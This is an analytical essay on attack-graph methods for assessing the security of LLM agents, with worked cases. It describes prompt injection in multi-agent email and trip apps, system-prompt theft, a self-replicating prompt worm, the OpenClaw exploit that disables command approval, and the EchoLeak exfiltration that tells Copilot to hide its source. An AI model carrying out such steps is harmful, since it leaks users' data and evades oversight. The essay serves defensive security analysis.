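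The rules also leave out the precondition that the attacker can get an instruction into the traveller's request. The traveller is the victim, so the attacker needs some way to do this, perhaps by publishing a ready-made prompt for people to copy. The graph has no step for this and counts an agent as open to attack if the agent receives user input and has the required flaws, whether or not an attacker can reach that input.

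### The email responder

The second application reads a user's emails and answers the important ones. An orchestrator assigns the work to four other agents, which fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer the messages.

The attacker first sends an email threatening the categorising agent and demanding its instructions. The agent includes them in its output, and the drafting agent sends them to the attacker in its reply. The attacker uses them to write a second email, which gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send a summary of them.

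The graph for this attack has six conclusions:

| Conclusion | Earlier conclusions it needs |
|---|---|
| A: The orchestrator is open to prompt injection | None |
| B: The fetcher can retrieve a malicious email | A |
| C: A threatening message can manipulate the categoriser | B |
| D: The categoriser can misclassify an email | B |
| E: The drafter can reveal internal instructions | A and C |
| F: The drafter can leak private data | A, D and E |

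The final leak requires three earlier conclusions together, plus facts about the drafter's model, connections and missing filter. The graph also shows that C and D both follow from B but do not depend on each other.

However, two of these dependencies don't match the attack that Gandhi and colleagues describe. They describe the first email as reconnaissance. An attacker who guessed how the application worked could skip it and send only the second email, so revealing the instructions is better described as a support attack than a necessary step. In the graph, preventing E also prevents F, so the company would wrongly believe that preventing E protected it from F.

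The order of A and B is also doubtful. The malicious text arrives in an email, so the fetcher has to retrieve it before any agent can follow it. The graph instead makes the retrieval depend on an earlier injection into the orchestrator. According to the graph, a filter on the user's request would stop the whole attack, but the user only asks the application to handle the day's emails.

Small mistakes in the facts can matter as much as mistakes in the rules. The printed list of facts for this application omits which model the categoriser uses, and without that fact MulVAL could not derive C, D, E or F. The published graph includes all four, so the fact is probably missing only from the printed list. But an analyst who left it out of MulVAL's input would get a graph with no data leak and no warning that anything was missing.

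### How ATAG calculates risk

ATAG has one score for agents and another for attack paths. An agent's score is its number of connections multiplied by the success rate of attacks on its model. By this measure, the categoriser has more potential impact than the drafter, because it has four connections and the drafter has three. But the drafter sends the stolen data outside the company.

To score a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of everything that a step needs. If several steps lead to the same goal, it takes the highest result. The 2021 extension instead calculates the probability that at least one of them succeeds. Two routes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 would score 0.30 in ATAG and 0.44 in the 2021 extension.

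The multiplication counts shared steps more than once. In the email graph, the final leak needs A directly and also needs D and E, whose scores already include A. If each of the six steps succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. ATAG's procedure counts A four times and B twice, so it calculates 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Gandhi and colleagues don't report a path score for either application, so this error doesn't affect any published result. To calculate one for the email case, they would also need a success rate for leaking GPT-4o mini's system prompt, which is missing from the database's record of that attack.

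### When every agent uses the same model

Even if each step were counted only once, multiplying the success rates would be correct only if the steps were independent, or if each rate came from tests in which the earlier steps had already succeeded. ATAG's rates come from separate tests of separate attacks. The steps may not be independent either, because every agent in both applications uses GPT-4o mini, so wording that works on one agent may well work on the next.

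If a route has three steps that each succeed 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. But if the same 60% of attempts succeed at every step, the probability is 0.6, and if every attempt that passes two steps fails the remaining one, it is zero. Given only the individual rates, the probability could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

This can change which route a company should deal with first. If the three-step route succeeds 21.6% of the time, it looks less dangerous than a single-step attack that succeeds 30% of the time, but if it succeeds 60% of the time, it looks twice as dangerous.

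*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) deals with this by calculating the worst case. Its system checks an agent's actions before they happen, using a graph of Datalog rules to follow sensitive data from file to file. In one example, an agent removes private information from a file, combines the result with another file and sends the combined file outside the company. The original file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the other file is sensitive with probability 0.2.

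If these are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files and the two files never leak together, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300. A monitor that blocks actions with at least a 30% risk would allow this one if it assumed independence.

The difference grows when an agent relies on the same tool repeatedly. If failures were independent, running a tool with a 10% failure rate twice on one file would leave a 1% risk. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk could stay at 10%.

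Calculating the worst case exactly becomes too slow as the graph grows. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that considers facts in pairs. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it.

They also assume that attackers can't change how often a tool fails. That assumption may be reasonable for a tool that sees only trusted input, but it is a poor one for prompt injection, where the attacker chooses the wording to make the model fail. Even a worst-case estimate based on old success rates can be too low if the attacker has found better wording.

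### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph can represent why several steps tend to succeed together. Each condition has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the conditions that lead directly to it. The analyst can add a shared cause, such as whether the attacker's wording works on the model that all the agents use.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the wording suits the model. Each of the three steps then succeeds 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Every step still has an overall success rate of 60%, but the chance that all three succeed is

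0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.378

This is well above the 0.216 for independent steps. The graph can also update its estimates during an attack. Once the first step succeeds, the chance that the other two will follow rises to 0.378 / 0.6 = 0.63, compared with 0.36 if the steps were independent. That could justify stopping an agent after one suspicious action.

The probabilities are hard to find. A condition with three direct causes needs eight, one for each combination of causes, but ATAG's database has at most one success rate per attack and model version. Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they need extra copies of a node to represent a condition that affects itself over time.

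*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares several methods and chooses Bayesian networks to combine its estimates. It notes that attack graphs can follow a multi-step attack but often rely on strong independence assumptions. A Bayesian network can rely on the same assumptions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network to estimate the harm from AI-assisted criminals, but still multiplies the probabilities of the separate ATT&CK tactics. Because the paper treats each tactic as necessary, the product can be correct if each probability assumes that the earlier tactics have succeeded. The paper describes the network as a starting point from which researchers can later relax the independence assumptions.

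### Success rates that vary and go out of date

The success rates are uncertain because a language model can respond differently to the same attack each time. If an attack works in six out of ten trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If a route had three independent steps, each with that result, the chance of completing it would be about 2% if all three rates were at the bottom of the range and 68% if they were all at the top.

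*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends repeating each test and reporting confidence intervals. It also suggests counting a test as a success for the attacker if any of several attempts works, since a real attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, a route that works 21.6% of the time has about a 91% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

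A success rate can also become wrong when a company changes its model, instructions or guardrails. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise companies to repeat their security tests after such changes and compare the results with the previous version's. ATAG's database partly allows this because each record includes a model version. But a new version has no records at first, and an old record is of little use to a company that runs the same model with different instructions.

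### Five common paths

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe five reference paths for attacks on agents:

| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
| P1: Direct prompt to tool misuse | The user's prompt makes the agent use a tool harmfully |
| P2: Indirect content to tool misuse | The agent reads a malicious file, email or web page and then misuses a tool |
| P3: Cross-tool pivot | The agent uses one tool in a way that prepares the conditions for misusing another |
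| P4: Index poisoning to response | A planted document stays in a searchable collection until a question retrieves it |
| P5: Multi-agent hop | One agent passes malicious instructions to others |

They write that these paths cover the majority of observed exploits, but don't give a count. They started with about 100 sources and read about 40 in full. The evidence they found for attacks on tools and retrieval was mostly peer-reviewed, while the evidence for defences against attacks that spread between agents came largely from preprints.

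A single attack can combine several paths. For example, the trip planner collects malicious content from a website, as in P2, and passes it to another agent, as in P5. The paths are therefore more useful as parts of a graph than as categories for counting attacks.

They also help show what ATAG's published rules leave out. ATAG can record an agent's tools with `execCode`, but none of the rules uses that fact, so an analyst would need new rules for P3. Its facts distinguish long-term memory from an immediate message, but the rules accept any channel. The rules therefore treat a planted instruction that waits in memory for a month the same as one that reaches the next agent immediately.

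Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring an application's security by the shortest path from untrusted input to a privileged action. A longer path is supposed to mean more barriers, but this measure doesn't work well where a step has several preconditions. In ATAG's email graph, an arrow runs directly from A to the rule for the final leak, so the shortest path contains only that rule. The measure would leave out the four other conclusions that the leak also needs.

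### Delayed effects

An attack through memory can pause for days between two steps. An ordinary attack graph can show that one step depends on the other, but not whether the defender has time to intervene. Timed attack graphs add this information by giving each step a duration or a probability of happening within a certain time.

Suppose an attacker plants a document just after the company has checked its document store, and the next check is certain to find it. The assistant could retrieve the document at any time, after an average wait of ten days. The chance that it does so within *t* days is then

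1 − e^(−t/10)

If the company checks every seven days, the attack has about a 50% chance of working before the next check. With daily checks, the chance falls to about 10%. A graph without times would show the same route in both cases.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that models with explicit times need many states and rely on values that people can rarely observe. For example, a company could probably measure how often its assistant retrieves a typical document, but estimating how long an attacker will wait before using a stolen password is much harder.

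Another approach is to record where the malicious material is stored. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph with separate nodes for outside content, the agent's current goal and the feedback from its actions. An auditor can use it to trace how a risk enters the system, persists, takes effect and spreads. The graph helps reconstruct a delayed attack but doesn't predict the length of the delay.

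### Prompts that copy themselves

Morris II, the worm that spreads between email assistants, creates a loop because each newly infected assistant can send the malicious prompt back or pass it on. ATLAS lists this kind of self-replication as a technique, but the label alone doesn't show where the copies can spread.

MulVAL can process a loop without running forever, because deriving the same conclusion again, such as that an assistant can become infected, adds nothing. The calculations that follow handle loops less reliably. ATAG's published procedure extends a path until it reaches a goal with no further steps, so it would never finish a circular path. The 2021 extension scores a condition only after scoring everything that leads to it, which is impossible when two conditions lead to each other.

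The Meta Attack Language (MAL), another way to write attack graphs, allows loops. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) also argues that MulVAL doesn't explicitly model attackers' and defenders' decisions, or the role of chance in whether an attack step succeeds.

Even with loops, an attack graph built on true-or-false conditions can show that the worm may reach an assistant, but not how many assistants it will probably infect. Suppose each infected assistant sends the prompt to 20 others and infects 10% of them. Each infection then causes two more on average, and the outbreak grows until the worm runs out of new targets. If a filter blocks 60% of the copies, each infection causes only 0.8 more on average, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant will infect about five in total. The possible routes are the same with and without the filter, so the company needs a model of the worm's spread as well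 as an attack graph.

### Lost context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so applications often drop or summarise the older parts of a long conversation. This may remove an injected instruction before the attacker needs it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists failures to maintain context among the threats that come from an agent's own weaknesses.

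This breaks the monotonicity assumption, so a MulVAL graph would still include the later steps and overstate the danger. But the lost text might instead be the developer's rule against sending files to strangers, and losing it would help the attacker. A graph built on the assumption that the rule stays in force would omit that attack.

Analysts can handle some of these cases by writing conditions more carefully. For example, the condition "the safety rule has left the context" can become true during an attack and enable another step. The graph can also have separate conditions for whether the attacker's instruction is in the current conversation, in long-term memory or in a stored document. A step in a later conversation would then require the instruction to be in memory or a stored document. If the application can restore a lost rule or delete a stored instruction during the attack, the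 analyst needs a state graph or times for each step.

### Do these graphs find real attacks?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every flaw and attack path they demonstrated. This is weak evidence that ATAG can find new ones, because they wrote the rules for those particular attacks. Even the rule for prompt injection differs between the two applications, and one email rule specifically covers fetching malicious mail. The tests show that MulVAL can connect the steps once someone has described them.

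Some researchers are trying to reduce this manual work. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) turns written reports about attacks into rules for an attack graph. This could keep the rules more up to date, but someone must still have noticed and reported each kind of attack step. Stevanovic and Wachter, who used language models to help write MulVAL's rules, have also given the resulting graphs to an AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses, but their paper doesn't fully evaluate that agent.

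The strongest evidence comes from *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests the attack routes it finds. It builds a graph from an agent's source code and configuration, with arrows showing which components call one another and how data and control pass between them. It then adds known weaknesses and the agent's existing guardrails, looks for routes from outside input to dangerous operations, and runs the agent to see whether each attack works.

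AgentLens was tested on five popular open-source programming agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It produced 70 routes, an average of 14 per agent, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. Twelve of the reported problems have received public vulnerability identifiers. The whole process took about 40 minutes per agent.

The confirmation rate was therefore about 63%. The other 26 routes may still be real, since AgentLens may have failed to write a working attack. AgentLens's general arrows for calls and data make it less dependent on known combinations of steps than ATAG is. But the weaknesses it includes still come from public reports and from searches based on OWASP's list for agents, so it could miss an unfamiliar type of flaw.

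On another application, Langflow, AgentLens detected 11 vulnerabilities. An earlier testing tool, AgentFuzz, detected three, and Agent Audit, which examines the code without running the application, detected none. The comparison suggests that following routes and testing them is worthwhile, though it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities all three tools missed.

Research on conventional attack graphs also has few good tests. *SoK: Harmonizing Attack Graphs and Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that many studies rely on DARPA2000, an old dataset that contains only attacks meant to overload a service. To measure what graphs of AI applications miss, researchers would need a set of agents with known flaws, chosen by people who did not write the graph's rules.

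## Recording real incidents as graphs

An attack graph contains every route that its facts and rules allow, whether or not anyone has taken it. An incident graph contains only the steps that someone observed, or has good reason to infer, in one or more real attacks. If an attack graph has no route from a web page to an employee's files, the attack is impossible according to the model, whereas an incident graph may lack that route because nobody has tried the attack or reported it.

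In an attack tree, an OR means that the attacker has a choice. In a record of one past attack, the attacker has already chosen, so an OR usually means that the analyst doesn't know which option the attacker took.

### ATLAS case studies

Each step in an ATLAS case study has a tactic, a technique and a short description. Case study AML.CS0050 covers an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, connects to messaging accounts and can run commands. A researcher at the security company depthfirst built the attack, which needs only one click from the victim. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes these stages:

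1. The victim opens a malicious web page.
2. A script on the page makes OpenClaw's control page send its access token, a secret that works like a password, to the attacker.
3. The script uses the victim's browser to connect to OpenClaw's gateway, the program on the victim's computer that controls the agent.
4. The script logs in with the stolen token.
5. It turns off the setting that asks the user to approve dangerous commands.
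6. It makes commands run directly on the computer instead of inside a container, which is an isolated environment.
7. It runs a command.

PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS record, has nine steps because it also includes two preparation steps. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the flaw that leaked the token.

The list doesn't show which steps depend on which. Logging in requires both the token and the connection, but the script could probably get these in either order. Steps 5 and 6 both require the login, but not each other. The list therefore shows only one of four possible orders. Step 6 is unnecessary on many computers, because OpenClaw uses a container only if the user has set one up.

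Since July 2022, MITRE ATLAS (2022) has also offered a simpler view of each case study, a "Navigator layer" that highlights the case study's techniques on the matrix. A layer helps compare an attack with a company's defences, but it doesn't show the order of the steps or any repetition. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, which copies case study AML.CS0051, lists 18 steps but only 17 techniques, so a layer would hide one of the steps.

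### Attack Flow

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes Attack Flow, a format that can record the missing dependencies. It extends STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging machine-readable threat information between security organisations, so a flow can refer to an existing STIX record of an attacker or a piece of malware. The Center's *Language* page defines five kinds of object.

| Object | What it records | Example from the one-click attack |
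|---|---|---|
| Flow | The name, the starting points and the scope | One incident, starting with the malicious page |
| Action | One use of a technique, with optional start and end times | Stealing the token |
| Asset | Something that an action changes or depends on | OpenClaw's settings |
| Condition | A statement with separate next steps for "true" and "false" | "Commands run inside a container" |
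| Operator | An AND or OR that joins several paths | An AND that joins the token and the connection |

In Attack Flow, an arrow from one action to another means that the later action depends on the effects of the earlier one and can start only after the earlier one has succeeded. Those effects may be a change to an asset, a piece of knowledge or the ability to run code. Such arrows represent chains and composites well, but like CWE and CAPEC, the format has no separate link for support attacks.

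An analyst can also point two arrows at the same action without an operator. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that readers then can't tell whether the action needed both paths or just one, but it allows the practice when the evidence doesn't show which.

Each object can have a confidence value from 0 to 100, and the specification translates ranges of values into words, such as "even odds" for 41 to 60 and "probable" for 61 to 80. Arrows have no confidence values because they are only references inside an object. An analyst who is certain that two steps happened but unsure whether the first made the second possible can put a condition with a low confidence value between them.

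The scope can be an incident, a campaign, an attacker, a piece of malware, an attack tree or "other". The same format can record one attack or show possible ones, so readers need to check a flow's scope before assuming that the events in it happened.

### The OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, all dated within the previous 16 days.

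| Case study | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, read stored credentials and gained full control inside the container by sending chat prompts |
| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | Researchers published an OpenClaw add-on, called a skill, with a hidden prompt that could run code on the user's computer |
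| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | A researcher demonstrated the one-click attack |
| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | Researchers hid an instruction in a web page that made OpenClaw run a script, which planted lasting instructions and let them send new commands |

Security researchers carried out all four of these attacks, although MITRE calls them "incidents". PromptRiskDB's copies of three of the records, including *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, label them as exercises, and MITRE describes the poisoned skill as a proof of concept. The cases are good evidence that the attacks work, but they don't show which methods criminals prefer.

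Some of the harm was also only potential. MITRE writes that the code in the poisoned skill "could then be used to steal credentials", so an incident graph should end with the code running, while an attack graph could continue to the theft.

MITRE combined the routes from its investigations into one graph to look for recurring techniques. It named direct and indirect prompt injection, use of an agent's tools, and changes to an agent's configuration as common techniques. The accompanying text gives no count for any technique and doesn't explain how MITRE decided which steps from different cases to treat as the same.

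The report also announces seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table of techniques doesn't mark which seven these are. Calling them unique is hard to reconcile with the claim in the same paragraph that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. Perhaps MITRE means that the ATLAS entries are new, although the behaviour was already known.

### Frequent steps and unavoidable steps

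Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced that the team had "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint normally means a step on every route to the attacker's goal, or in graph terms, a minimal cut of one step. MITRE's report instead describes focusing on the techniques that appear most often.

None of the seven stages of the one-click attack gives the language model an instruction. The script works through the victim's browser and OpenClaw's gateway and sends the final command directly to the gateway, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. MITRE's summaries of the other three cases all include a prompt from the attacker, so prompts are common in this small sample, but they aren't a chokepoint that every attack must pass through.

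A single attack that omits a step shows that attackers can do without it. They may also be able to do without a step that appears in every recorded attack. For example, if every burglar on a street has come in through an unlocked front door, locking the doors may only send the next one to a window.

A step can also be unavoidable for one goal but not another. depthfirst describes a shorter attack on an OpenClaw installation that anyone can reach from the internet. The attacker steals the token the same way, then logs in directly and reads the victim's data. Both versions need the stolen token, but only the longer one needs a connection through the victim's browser.

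The ranking could easily lead a company to begin with the wrong defence. MITRE recommends countering prompt injection with guardrails and limits on tool use. It lists mitigations for malicious links, container escape and changes to the agent's configuration only as "Still Under Investigation". The one-click attack uses all three techniques, and configuration changes are also on MITRE's list of common techniques. A company that applied the recommended defences against prompt injection would still have been vulnerable to the one-click attack until it updated OpenClaw.

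Frequency also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the techniques. MITRE's table groups direct, indirect and triggered prompt injection under one heading, which places prompt injection higher in the ranking than it would be if each type were counted separately.

Frequency is still a reasonable guide to where a company should start, because a defence against a common step may interrupt many attacks. But four demonstrations are too few to show which techniques are "likeliest", the word used in the announcement's title.

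### Routes that nobody has taken

Merging incidents can create routes that did not occur in any of them. Suppose two companies with AI assistants each report an attack:

- At the first company, an attacker plants a document, the assistant follows the instruction in it, and the assistant emails private files to the attacker.
- At the second company, an attacker sends an email, the assistant follows the instruction in it, and the assistant overwrites the company's bank details.

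If an analyst merges the two graphs at "the assistant follows the instruction", the result has two beginnings, one shared step and two endings. This gives four routes, but only two of them happened. The other two run from the planted document to the false bank details and from the email to the stolen files.

The number of extra routes grows quickly. If *n* incidents share one middle step but have different beginnings and endings, the merged graph has *n*² routes, of which *n*² − *n* are new. Four incidents would give 16 routes, 12 of them new. If the four incidents shared two steps and also differed between those steps, the graph would have 4³ = 64 routes, 60 of them new.

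Some of the new routes may be possible. The planted document could lead to false bank details if the first company's assistant has permission to change documents, but not if it can only read them. The shared label shows that both attackers used the same technique, but the technique may not have let them do the same things next.

Merging steps by tactic can also create loops that aren't in the individual attacks. In the one-click attack, the attacker steals a credential and then runs a command. With the poisoned skill, the code runs first and could then steal credentials. The merged graph therefore has arrows in both directions between Credential Access and Execution.

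A tester can use the new routes as ideas for attacks to try on a real system. If the graph is meant to record what happened, the simplest precaution is to label every arrow with its case study, so that readers can see when a route switches from one incident to another.

This precaution fails if the analyst merges two uses of the same technique in a single attack. In April 2026, Oeltjenbruns recorded case study AML.CS0051 as an attack flow in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* and kept the repeated technique as two separate actions. The researchers write the prompt for the web page in one action and the lasting instructions in the other. Merging them would hide that the two prompts do different jobs at different times.

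### Sequences of tactics

With enough incident records, researchers could look for sequences that many attackers follow. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues set out to do this in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025). They took all 26 attack scenarios in ATLAS when they collected their data, covering 2016 to 2024, and used scripts to extract the phases of each attack. They treated each phase as a tactic and the actions within it as techniques.

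One of their examples is an exercise in which Microsoft's staff attacked the company's own Azure machine-learning service. It has eight phases:

1. They collect published information about the models.
2. They enter the internal network with valid accounts.
3. They find the training data and the model file.
4. They copy both.
5. They use the copies to create inputs that should fool the model.
6. They get access to the model through an exposed interface.
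7. They test the inputs on the live system.
8. They carry out the attack.

The example shows that the order of steps in an attack can vary. Foundjem and colleagues' general account of attacks on machine learning places exfiltration in the final phase, but here the team copies the model and data halfway through.

The order of the phases also differs from their dependencies. Phase 7 needs the inputs from phase 5 and the access from phase 6. But the team may not have needed those inputs, or any of the earlier break-in, to gain the access in phase 6, because the interface was already exposed. A program that counted pairs of neighbouring phases would record that phase 6 followed phase 5, and a reader could mistake this for phase 5 enabling phase 6.

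The sample is also small for finding patterns. The study's copy of ATLAS had 14 tactics, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs of different tactics. If all 26 scenarios had eight phases, they would contain 26 × 7 = 182 pairs of consecutive phases, an average of one per possible pair of tactics. A pair that appeared five or six times would stand out, but this could also happen because researchers used similar methods or wrote up their work in similar ways.

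Foundjem and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract threats from a random sample of 300 scientific articles drawn from 4,820 search results, but they did not use it to extract the phases from ATLAS. They combined the resulting 55 threats with the 26 ATLAS scenarios and 12 cases from the AI Incident Database. They call all 93 "real-world" scenarios, but 59% came from the scientific literature, where an attack may have worked only in an experiment.

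They tested GPT-4o on a different task, sorting 200 software vulnerabilities into eight classes. Adding GPT-4o to a simpler classifier raised the average score across the classes (macro-F1) from 0.71 to 0.87. This result doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o extracts the steps of an attack from an article.

The cases from the AI Incident Database also involved some guesswork. One concerns Tek Fog, an app reported to spread political propaganda in India. Foundjem and colleagues write that it "may" have used a language model such as GPT-2, but they list the use of a pre-trained model among its techniques. Once that technique is in a sequence with the others, readers can't tell the guess from the reported steps.

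### The ATLAS Knowledge Graph

In May 2026, MITRE announced another graph with a different purpose, the ATLAS Knowledge Graph. A knowledge graph stores items and the relationships between them, such as a technique and the tactic it serves. Cunningham and Dotter describe this one as an interactive way to explore and query the ATLAS catalogue, and MITRE plans to use it as the source of information for an AI agent.

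Cunningham and Dotter don't define the links, and nothing in their announcement suggests that a link between two techniques means that one enables the other. MITRE ATLAS stores its tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies as lists, which support links such as "this technique serves this tactic" or "this case study includes this technique". Until MITRE defines the links more clearly, it is safer to read them as "is related to".

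For example, one link connects prompt injection to case study AML.CS0051, and another connects the case study to drive-by compromise, the technique of reaching a victim through a web page. These links show that both techniques appear in the same attack but not which came first, although in this case the agent had to fetch the web page before it could read the injected instruction. If someone asked the planned AI agent what an attacker is likely to do after a prompt injection, it could list techniques that merely appear in the same case studies. The steps in the case studies would be better evidence, provided that the planned agent also used their order and descriptions.

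### Missing steps and unreported attacks

Investigators often don't know how an attack began. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* page recommends starting the flow for such an attack with a condition stating that the way in is unknown. If there are several possible ways in, the analyst should join them with an OR. Either approach is better than starting with the first known step, which would make the record look complete.

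The end of an attack may also be missing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices Guide* gives the example of an attack by a group called MuddyWater, where the security company Cisco couldn't obtain the final piece of malware. The guide suggests possible effects based on the group's earlier campaigns, and marks the uncertainty with an OR operator, confidence values and descriptions.

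That is sensible for one flow but risky for statistics. If researchers later count those possible effects as observations, they will treat the group's past behaviour as new evidence of the same behaviour. This could easily happen, because Attack Flow's *Example Flows* page offers its collection for finding statistical patterns. A program could leave out actions with low confidence values, but only if analysts record those values. In Oeltjenbruns's flow for the OpenClaw attack, the confidence and time fields are blank.

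Oeltjenbruns's flow also includes a step in which the victim mistakes the researchers' website for an official OpenClaw page. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* calls the attack an example, so the victim's mistake was probably part of the researchers' scenario. The mistake wasn't strictly necessary, since the hidden instruction would have reached OpenClaw whatever the victim's reason for asking it to summarise the page.

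Many attacks on AI systems are also missing entirely because no one reports them, as Krawczyk and colleagues point out. The reported attacks, like the 36 promptware cases, are not a random sample, partly because companies may prefer not to disclose attacks on them.

Selective reporting can reverse a ranking by frequency, as these assumed figures show.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 100 |
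| Success rate | 1% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 50 |
| Share of successful attacks reported | 100% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 5 |

Method A appears in twice as many reports, although Method B had five times the success rate. Merging the reports into one graph wouldn't correct this mismatch or show the 990 failed attempts with Method A, from which a defender could learn what stopped them. Attack Flow can record such failures through the "false" branch of a condition, but only if someone reports them.

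## One attack described in each notation

Few attacks on AI systems are as fully documented in public as EchoLeak. Its discoverers described every step, as well as two versions that required more action by the victim, so an analyst can write the same facts in each notation and compare which ones each notation can represent.

### What happened

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how it functions and found the flaw in January 2025. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and took five months in all to fix the flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected.

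The discoverers' own account comes from Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In general terms, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email's instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's prompt-injection filter misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
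3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites, but its filter overlooks some less common ways of writing them.
5. The employee's browser treats the address as an image and tries to load it automatically.
6. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request to the attacker's server.

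The stolen information is part of the address, so the attacker has it as soon as the request arrives. In one earlier version the employee had to click a link, and in another they had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, which hid the source of the answer.

"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but the attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot a question that leads it to the email. Goldman's description, in which Copilot reads emails in the background, leaves out this condition.

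Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the same steps. They worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Category labels

Ravia matches EchoLeak to three OWASP categories (LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04) and considers LLM01, prompt injection, the best single label. Reddy and Gujral label each step separately and use five categories from OWASP's 2023 edition (LLM01, LLM02, LLM06, LLM08 and LLM09).

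Both lists include LLM01 and LLM02, but LLM02 probably means something different in each, because OWASP renumbered its categories between editions. LLM02 was insecure output handling in 2023 and became sensitive information disclosure in 2025. Ravia doesn't name an edition, though the 2025 one fits better, because LLM04 is data poisoning there and was denial of service in 2023. If Ravia did use the 2025 edition, the lists share prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and the latter has a different number in each.

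The official vulnerability record has a similar problem. Microsoft first labelled the weakness CWE-77 (command injection), but the label changed to CWE-74 (injection) on 20 February 2026, according to the change history on yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711*. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, has the earlier label. CWE-77 is a subcategory of CWE-74, so a count at the CWE-74 level would group the two records together, while a count of exact labels would separate them.

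Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* has a longer list, with seven techniques from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue. Two of them are Image Rendering and Abuse Trusted Sites. The attacker needed the trusted site only because the browser would have refused to load the image from anywhere else, but a reader could take the two techniques for separate ways of getting the data out.

### Kill-chain stages

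In the promptware kill chain, Brodt and colleagues record four stages for EchoLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective. Bypassing the link filter and bypassing the browser's list of approved sites both fall under the last stage and are not listed separately, although they took the discoverers the most ingenuity. Eight of the other 35 cases, including one in which GitHub Copilot ran an attacker's code, have the same four stages.

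A fixed list of stages may also encourage analysts to include stages they have no evidence for. The cloud security company Aviatrix says EchoLeak involved lateral movement and command and control, and gives its status as "exploited in the wild". Ravia's account has no step that corresponds to either stage, and GCVE's copy of the official record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Aviatrix may be describing what an attacker could do next, but a reader would take its chain for a record of what happened.

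### An attack tree

The tree below includes all three ways of getting the data out.

- Obtain private data from Copilot (SAND)
  - A: get the email past the prompt-injection filter
  - B: have Copilot retrieve the email
  - C: have Copilot put private data in a web address
  - D: get the address past the link filter
  - Send the data to the attacker's server (OR)
    - E: the employee clicks the link
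    - F: the browser loads an image through SharePoint, after the employee accepts an invitation
    - G: the browser loads an image through Teams

The tree has three routes, which differ only in their last step. The instruction not to mention the email does not fit well in the tree. The theft works without that instruction, so putting it under the SAND would make it look necessary, but leaving it out would lose a step that helped the attacker avoid notice.

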